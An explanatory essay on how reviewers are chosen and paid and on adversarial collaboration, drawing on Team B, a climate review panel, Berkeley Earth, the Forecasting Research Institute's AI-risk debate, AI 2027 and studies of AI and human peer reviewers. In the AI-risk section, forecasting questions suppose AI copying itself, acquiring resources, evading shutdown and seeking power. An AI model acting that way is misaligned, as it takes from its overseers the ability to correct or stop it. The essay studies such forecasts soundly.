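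The panel's own estimates were inaccurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number of about 235. It also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that one might exist anyway. If the panel would have inferred a threat whether or not it found such a system, the evidence had no effect on its conclusion.

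In 1989 an internal CIA review concluded that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast Soviet nuclear forces would modernise. Team B had therefore pushed for higher estimates when they were already too high, although some of the later ones may have been too high because of its influence. Pipes defended the panel by saying that its subject was Soviet intentions, not weapon counts. This reasonably answers complaints about the bombers, but intentions are much harder to check afterward, so it also leaves few ways to test the panel's work.

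### The Climate Working Group

The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, hand-picked five scientists in 2025 to review the evidence on climate change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The White House had recently dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the official National Climate Assessment. In July the five published a report that questioned the severity of global warming. According to a news story reposted by the International District Energy Association (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) soon proposed to scrap its "endangerment finding", on which federal limits on greenhouse gases legally rest, and its head used the five scientists' report in support.

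More than 85 climate scientists responded in September with a joint review of over 400 pages, accusing the group of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting published studies. That month, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

Two campaigning organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued. A 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to hold open meetings and include a balance of viewpoints. The Energy Department argued that the law did not apply because it had only convened the group "to exchange facts or information". It did not deny failing to meet either requirement (Friedman, New York Times). The Justice Department eventually stopped contesting the claim, and the judge ordered the government to hand over the group's records within two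 weeks (E&E News, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*).

On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the group was a federal advisory committee and had not been exempt from the law governing such committees (Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026)). According to the Climate Litigation Database, he found that releasing the records had made up for the earlier secrecy, and he dismissed the EPA from the case because there was no persuasive evidence that it had broken this law. The ruling dealt with how the department had set up the group and did not decide whether the group's science was right.

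An official who picks reviewers because they oppose the usual view can nearly always find enough of them. In a field of 1,000 specialists, if 3% reject the usual view, there are 30 candidates, enough for six five-person panels. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the panel's agreement about how well the evidence supports its view. Its objections may still be correct, and other people can check them one by one, as the 85 scientists did. But such a report presents only one side, so readers should wait for the other side's response before judging it.

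Team B and the Climate Working Group each introduced a bias of their own. The organisers could easily have countered it by including members who thought the original estimate erred in the other direction, or by letting the people under criticism reply in the same volume, as the MIT team did in the Sussex book.

### A sceptic rebuilds the temperature record

Critics of NASA's temperature record thought that the agency had used poor weather stations, adjusted the readings in a convenient direction, or mistaken the growth of cities for a warming climate. Clear Climate Code's rewrite of NASA's program did not address these doubts. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, shared some of them, and in 2010 he started Berkeley Earth to re-estimate the temperature record from the raw readings. The project received $150,000 from a foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist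 who has funded opponents of climate policy. Judith Curry, later a member of the Climate Working Group, worked with the team on its first papers.

Berkeley Earth used about 39,000 stations, several times as many as earlier groups. It also replaced the step that critics trusted least, the correction for jumps in readings that can occur when a station moves or gets a new thermometer. Other groups estimate the size of the jump and adjust the record to remove it. Muller's team cut the record at the jump, treated the two pieces as separate stations, and calculated which regional temperatures best fitted all the pieces. To test the effect of cities, they compared very rural stations with the full set.

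In October 2011 the Berkeley Earth team reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, closely matching earlier records. Urban heating had almost no effect on the trend. The team varied the disputed judgement calls and got the same result.

The builder's expectations also matter, because they affect how likely a false result is. Suppose that a researcher who expects warming would report it 99% of the time if it were real. If it were not real, wishful choices would still lead this researcher to report it 50% of the time. A doubter's choices lean the other way, so the figures might be 60% and 5%. Then

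strength of evidence = chance of the report if warming is real ÷ chance of the report if it is not

The believer's report of warming doubles the odds that it is real (0.99 ÷ 0.50), while the doubter's report multiplies them by 12 (0.60 ÷ 0.05). A reader who began at even odds would end at about 66% after the believer's report alone, or 92% after the doubter's alone. Because the doubter expected to find no warming, a report of none from them would multiply the odds against warming by only 2.4.

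The weight Muller's result deserves therefore depends on how doubtful he was beforehand. In 2004 he wrote that he was concerned about global warming and thought human-made carbon dioxide might contribute to it. He doubted the quality of the evidence, and the story of a converted sceptic exaggerates how much he changed his mind. He could have avoided this uncertainty by publishing a numerical forecast of his result before starting work.

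The result also failed to persuade some of the people it was meant for. Anthony Watts, who runs a blog critical of climate science, had promised to accept whatever Berkeley Earth found, even if it proved him wrong. He then rejected the results, partly because the team had analysed 60 years of data and he thought only the last 30 were suitable for testing station quality. If he and Muller had agreed on the period beforehand, he could not have raised that objection.

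### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent arguments of this kind. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted it as an alternative to the usual exchange of critiques and replies. The details vary, but the main steps are:

1. The two sides write down what they disagree about, and each describes the other's view in terms the other accepts.
2. They agree on a test for which their views predict different results.
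3. Each side states in advance what it expects and what would count against it.
4. They collect the evidence, often with a neutral umpire, and publish together.

The second step can be simple when the rival views make predictions about the same quantity. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) describes two studies of 6,181 Americans that tested three hypotheses about who resists changing political beliefs in response to evidence. One graph of resistance against ideology can test all three. Resistance should rise from left to right if conservatives are more rigid, be highest at both ends if extremists are, and stay flat if neither group is.

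Theories that explain different things are harder to compare. The largest recent joint study by opponents, published in *Nature* in April 2025 by the Cogitate Consortium, tested two theories of consciousness on 256 people. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Its supporters locate consciousness mainly at the back of the brain, and they predicted that regions there would stay active and synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely. Its supporters predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it disappeared.

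Researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments, using three kinds of brain recording. Some of each theory's predictions were correct and others were wrong. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation. The front of the brain held some information about the image, but the second burst was mostly missing.

Neither side gave up its theory. After the first results came out in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiments had tested predictions that some of its supporters had made but that did not follow from the theory's core. This is a serious weakness. According to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a related project, it comes about because a test on which every theory must make a prediction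 can miss what matters most to each of them. Some theories need extra assumptions to make any prediction, so their supporters have little confidence in the prediction and can easily drop the assumptions afterward.

Still, each side had put its predictions in writing, so neither could present the result as a clear victory. If supporters of one theory had run the study alone, they might have reported only the half that succeeded.

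### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

No experiment can test whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, therefore asked opponents to look for earlier events that would bring their forecasts closer together. It calls such an event, or the question of whether it will happen, a crux.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy funded the study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

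The project ran through April and May 2023. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, mostly for hourly pay. They debated on a private forum and met one opponent by video every two weeks, usually with a moderator. In a final survey, each group summarised the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

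| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. In an earlier, larger tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that neither side moved the other much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

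### What a crux is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely a yes was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if the answer were yes. The organisers used these estimates to calculate what the forecast would be if the answer were no.

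A simple way to value a crux for one person is

expected move = chance of yes × change in forecast if yes + chance of no × change in forecast if no

counting every change as positive. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her forecast would rise to 28% if it did and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. Her expected move is 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 percentage points.

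Dramatic events can be worth very little by this measure. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. But the median sceptic gave this a 0.25% chance, so a yes contributes only 0.003 points to the expected move. (The study itself scored changes on a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%.)

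The organisers tested whether a question would reduce two people's disagreement by comparing the gap between their forecasts before and after each answer. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The typical pair on this question were a sceptic and a concerned participant with the aliases Blake and Yael.

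| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The organisers combined the two estimates of the probability of a yes into a single figure of about 22%. Weighting the gap after a yes and the gap after a no accordingly gives 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, so learning the answer should narrow the gap by about one point on average. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points, or about 5% of the disagreement. Their logarithmic scoring may explain the difference.

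A yes would drive Blake and Yael further apart. They can expect to agree more only because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael. This small gain depends on their different estimates of the chance of a yes. Each person's forecast today is the average of their two possible later forecasts, weighted by the chance they give each answer. If Blake and Yael had given the same chance, and Yael remained more worried than Blake after either answer, the expected gap would be the same as it is now. On this simple measure, opponents should therefore look for events that they consider important and whose likelihood they disagree about.

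Two popular questions had no value for the median person in either group: whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. The best questions mostly differed between the groups. The concerned group cared about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and actual cases of AI seeking power.

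For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, most of the concerned participants would be reassured, but the median sceptic would not move. This question was also the most likely to widen the gap between the groups, because the concerned participants mostly expected the answer to be no, which would leave them more worried.

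These values are rough. They come from 22 people chosen for their strong disagreement, and most forecasts took ten minutes. The study also did not measure how several surprises together would change anyone's view. Participants may have imagined different events for the same question. A sceptic might picture an AI that barely meets the definition of resisting shutdown, while a concerned participant might picture one that defies a government.

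### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The AI 2027 team expect AI to change the world radically once it automates AI research. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will spread gradually, like those of electricity or the internet. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of their claims, including the claim that AI progress has strict speed limits.

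At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. They wrote in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that they were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft of the essay, and the others revised it until it represented their views. The essay lists 11 points of agreement. For example, both sides thought AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029.

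Opposing growth forecasts often start out almost the same. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI can do 15-minute tasks today and that this length will take 4.5 months to double. One expects every later doubling to take just as long, and the other expects each to take 10% less time than the one before, as in the AI 2027 timelines model.

| Time from now | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
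|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | About 9,900 hours |

Ordinary measurement error could hide the difference after one year. The difference would be obvious after three years, but by then it may be too late for the forecast to be of much use. The two camps disagree about more than this one curve, but their broader forecasts also start out similar, because both expected AI to remain an ordinary technology until it can do nearly everything that people can.

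Opponents can agree on a prediction and still be wrong, and a joint study has no opponent to challenge what both sides believe. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. AI systems solved prominent open problems in mathematics in 2026, so if mathematics counts as science, that expectation failed more than two years before the date it was meant to cover.

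The essay ended with a promise to develop measurements that would show early which future was arriving. As of early October 2026, the AI Futures Project's blog posts included no such joint work. Meanwhile, Kapoor and Narayanan worked with other researchers on a relevant test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. People who had written the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers.

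The test addresses whether AI can take over AI research, which may be the main disagreement between the camps. However, no member of the AI 2027 team took part. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and one grader belonged to the core team, some of whose members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed this view. Before the experiment, they surveyed a group consisting almost entirely of the paper's co-authors, and two-thirds said that a failure might be due to the software connecting the AI to its tools. A second run with different software and a different model failed in similar ways, which partly answers that concern. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and two papers are a small sample. They published most of their records and invited opponents to join the next study.

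### Whether anyone has to change their mind

Critics can point out that participants in adversarial collaborations seldom abandon their views. The AI risk study took roughly 1,200 hours of participants' time, judging by the medians, and left a gap of about 20 points. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of people who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One respondent objected that scientists' prior opinions are irrelevant to science. Others had learned when their own intuition held and when their opponent's did.

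Defenders reply that finding out where a disagreement lies is useful in itself. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger argued that policy debates rest on forecasts people seldom state, and that making each side's starting point visible helps. The study also ruled out some explanations for the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance in nearly all economically important fields by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant), so a funder hoping to settle their dispute would waste money on another estimate of whether such AI will arrive this century.

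The two groups' forecasts were also much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

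This reply is convincing on the available evidence, but the study explained only part of the disagreement. The best near-term question accounted for about 5% of the gap between the forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the rest to general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. These starting points help explain both forecasts, but nobody has a test to show which is better.

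Opponents can often locate their disagreement more precisely with a forecasting model than with a personal estimate, because they can put each side's values into the program one at a time and see which ones change the forecast date. titotal and the makers of AI 2027 had already narrowed most of their argument to the shape of one curve. They could then have named a date and, for each side, a range of time horizons that would count against it. AI systems may make candidate questions easier to find, and *CruxBench* (2026) includes instructions for having them generate cruxes. The opponents would still have to commit in advance to what each answer would mean.

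## Experiments on choosing and paying reviewers

The organisers of the debate between AI sceptics and safety researchers ran it only one way, so nobody can tell how it would have gone with other participants or different pay. Researchers in medicine, environmental regulation and law have run controlled experiments on reviewers, in which randomly chosen groups examine the same or similar material under different conditions. None of these experiments tested reviews of a forecasting model, so the results are a guide only where the work is similar.

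### Errors planted in medical papers

An experimenter has to know which errors a paper contains to measure what reviewers miss. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses to it and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. According to *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer spotted more than five.

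Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%.

Two of the three groups received training, either face to face or from a self-taught package. According to a summary from the publishing non-profit ASAPbio, trained reviewers at first found significantly more major errors than the others, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

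The BMJ reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper found it, compared with under 40% of those who did not. The reviewers were worse at spotting errors about a study's context. In an earlier experiment with an invented manuscript, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*. Reviewers could easily make the same mistake with a forecast whose summary goes further than its model supports.

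A reviewer of a forecasting model may do better than these reviewers if they can run the program, as titotal did with AI 2027. But these detection rates are weak evidence of how often reviewers would question a judgement call, because every planted error had a known right answer and a judgement call doesn't.

### What several reviewers add

If each reviewer finds a share p of the errors, and they miss errors independently, then n reviewers together find

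share found = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 30%, three reviewers together find 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of the errors on average, and it takes seven to find more than 90%. The BMJ result suggests that these estimates are too optimistic, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. If each reviewer had a 60% chance of finding any error in the easier half and no chance of finding the rest, the average reviewer would still find 30%, but no number of reviewers would find more than half.

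| Reviewers | Errors found if all are equally hard | Errors found if half are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

A recent test with AI reviewers came out between these two extremes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so using several helped a great deal. But if the eleven systems in the results had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and they should have caught all 100.

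All seven undetected errors were omissions. For instance, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. The missing speed-up formula in the AI 2027 supplement was also an omission. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a modeller gains much more from a second system than from a second run.

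AI reviewers also resemble one another more than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for different people. The low overlap between people is partly encouraging, since each extra person brings new points. But it doesn't show that people miss errors independently, because they may comment on different things only out of differing interests.

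### AI systems as error-finders

In several of these tests, AI systems found a much larger share of planted errors than the BMJ's reviewers had, though the papers and errors were different. The AI systems' detection rates may already be out of date, given how quickly detection improved in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's test. Three of the four tests in the table below also measured false complaints.

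Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. They planted 90 errors to test how many it caught, and checked by hand 316 of the problems it flagged in published papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and tested twelve systems on both the altered papers and clean copies. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes an automated tool that specialises in citations and references.

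| Test | Planted errors caught | Complaints judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 60% | 17% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, for the best system in each | Below 10% for most systems |
| *sciwrite-lint* | 67 of 68 | 60%, with another 26% uncertain |
| Litvak | 71%, for the best system | Not measured |

The citation tool's results show why a high catch rate isn't enough. It caught nearly every fake citation and broken cross-reference that its makers planted, with no false alarms. On real papers it raised an average of 65 flags each, and most of those in the sample were wrong, largely because the tool had trouble looking up references that lacked a standard identifier.

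Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable in Zubeldia and colleagues' test. The adjudicators judged 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. This is a serious weakness for checking forecasting models, which consist largely of equations. A modeller could test each complaint by running the program, but that takes time. Other AI systems did most of the adjudicating. The team had also built one of the twelve systems, Skepthical, which came first in astrophysics.

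Claude Code, an AI coding agent, detected far more errors when Zubeldia and colleagues gave it the full instructions they had written for Skepthical instead of one sentence asking for a referee's report. Its detection rate rose from 29% to 61% in astrophysics and from 34% to 73% in machine learning. In astrophysics, the agent with the short prompt read each paper and replied, while the agent with the long prompt also wrote and ran 21 programs to check calculations. The agent with the long prompt could also have looked up the cited papers, but never did. Skepthical, which was required to retrieve them, caught 47% of the citation errors, compared with the agent's 27%.

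*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports a similar effect in two weaker models, which caught 12% of errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22% when told to verify the paper's claims. So if a modeller asks an AI system for general comments on a forecast and gets few, the forecast may still contain many errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues left out questions such as whether an experiment was adequate or an interpretation reasonable, because these usually have no agreed answer. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing judgement by asking scientists whether each criticism was correct, important and well supported. On all three combined, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human did, but more of their correct ones were important. The comparison probably favoured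 the AI systems because they were limited to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine. The scientists also identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews, including a poor grasp of a specialist field's usual methods.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Even a capable reviewer may keep quiet about a fault. The best experiment on this concerns pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Every year, factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. A factory could choose an auditor known for leniency, and the average fee of about 24,000 rupees did not cover the cost of proper measurements.

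Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, which they selected at random. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the measurements and a small profit.
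3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 73% of factories were at 75% to 100% of the limit. Repeat measurements showed only 19% of factories in that range and 59% above the limit. The reform cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

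Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

Pollution at the reformed factories fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones cut their emissions. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that figure, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

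The reformed factories got random assignment, central payment and spot checks as a single package, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Duflo and colleagues doubted that some parts would work alone. They thought central payment, for example, would achieve little if factories could still choose lenient auditors. There is weaker evidence on accuracy pay, which started a year after the rest. Reported pollution at the reformed factories then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but every auditor of a reformed factory became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

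The spot checks are the hardest part to copy in forecasting. An engineer could measure the same chimney again, usually within a couple of weeks, but a forecast for 2035 cannot be checked against the outcome until 2035. A funder could send a random fifth of models to a second reviewer, but agreement between the two reviewers would not show that either was right. A second reviewer can immediately confirm a slip such as a coding error, however, so it would be easier to pay reviewers for accuracy on slips than on judgement calls.

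### Experts told which side had hired them

The lenient auditors in Gujarat had obvious commercial reasons to misreport. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether experts favour a client even when the client's case doesn't affect their pay. They invited forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to a free training course, then paid them to assess sex offenders from case files. A lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and told some that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defence. All 108 experts then scored the same offenders for the same fee.

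The experts scored offenders on two standard scales. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) requires an expert to judge an offender's personality, and a score of 30 or more is generally considered dangerous. The Static-99R, which estimates the chance of reoffending, relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher than those who thought they worked for the defence, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in under 3%. The Static-99R scores differed in the same direction, but by less.

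The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert showed the bias. When the researchers later sent participants their scores, the participants tended to think that other kinds of expert were vulnerable to the bias, rather than their own.

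This is the experiment closest to forecasting, since the Static-99R is a small forecasting model and the experts supplied its inputs. The wider gap on the PCL-R suggests that loyalty has more effect where a scale leaves more to judgement. McAuliff and Arter found a similar pattern when they asked 100 experts to review a police interview with a child on behalf of either the prosecution or the defence. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, the experts' planned testimony favoured their own side only when the interview had no blatant faults. A reviewer hired by a modeller may similarly report an obvious bug but be lenient about an arguable assumption.

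Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of an abuse case and told each that the defence, a prosecuting party or the court had hired them. Final ratings of the witness's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups, but those hired by the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the witness than those hired by the prosecuting party. Asking half the participants to list rival explanations and compare the evidence with each one in a grid did not make their use of evidence more balanced. A commissioned review of a forecast could therefore reach a fair overall verdict and still give a one-sided account of the reasons.

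All these experiments assigned experts to a side at random, whereas real experts can turn work down. Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists for *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* and found that those more strongly opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. In real cases, experts' existing views could therefore add to the effect of being hired by one side.

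### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A team without a real critic can ask a member to act as one. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether such a devil's advocate has the same effect as someone who actually disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant favoured low compensation in a legal case and read arguments that seemed to come from other members of a group but were all written by the researchers. Two members always agreed with the participant. A third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Participants learned either that this dissenter was sincere or that the experimenter had assigned the role, but the arguments were worded identically either way. Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

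People who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original opinion, while those who heard a sincere dissenter gave more thought to other possibilities. In a second experiment, groups with a sincere dissenter also produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, whether or not the groups knew the advocate's own opinion. Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Behavioral Scientist).

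Another experiment was more favorable to assigned critics. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, which means debating a plan against a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer. No group had a sincere dissenter, so this does not contradict Nemeth's result. The experiment suggests that a team that cannot find a sincere dissenter should ask for criticism of its assumptions before it builds a complete rival model.

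Both sets of experiments used short tasks, and neither tested whether dissent makes forecasts more accurate. Team B's members sincerely disagreed with the CIA, but their estimates were too high.

### Selection, payment and publication

Reviewer independence has at least four parts, and the experiments provide different amounts of evidence on each.

**Who selects the reviewer.** Auditors in Gujarat became more honest once factories could no longer choose them, but other conditions changed at the same time. The experts in Murrie and colleagues' study leaned toward the side they were assigned to, even though the assignment was random. A funder who picks reviewers at random should therefore also avoid telling them whose case they are supposed to help. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers of its own AI reports instead of picking them at random.

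None of these experiments varied only who paid the reviewer, so they leave open whether the source of a fee biases a review. The forensic experts favored the side they thought had hired them even though the fee was the same either way, which shows that a reviewer can favor a side without any financial reason.

The only evidence on making reviewers' pay depend on their findings is the jump in Gujarat when accuracy pay began, and that pay was not randomly assigned. ERROR pays reviewers a fee plus a bonus for finding serious errors, but it has not randomly assigned some reviewers to receive only the fee. So nobody knows whether the bonus leads reviewers to find more errors or to exaggerate the ones they find.

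Godlee and colleagues asked a randomly chosen group of reviewers to sign their reports. Those who signed found about as many errors as those who did not. Hiding the paper's authorship from some reviewers also made no difference to the number of errors they found, but it made them less likely to recommend rejection. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers are more cautious when they know the reviewed party can suppress their report.

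No experiment has tested any of these four elements on reviewers of a forecasting model. Researchers could give every reviewer the same model, with several planted mistakes and several assumptions that all favour an early date. They would randomly assign each reviewer to believe that either the modeller or a critic had hired them, then count how many mistakes and how many slanted assumptions each group reported.

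An experiment would need about 22 reviewers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the biggest in Murrie and colleagues' study. At ERROR's maximum fee of 1,000 francs, that would cost 44,000 francs. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 87 reviewers in each group. Finding 174 people who know enough about AI timelines and have not already taken a side would be hard, so the experimenters might have to begin with a field that has more reviewers, such as the economics of new drugs.
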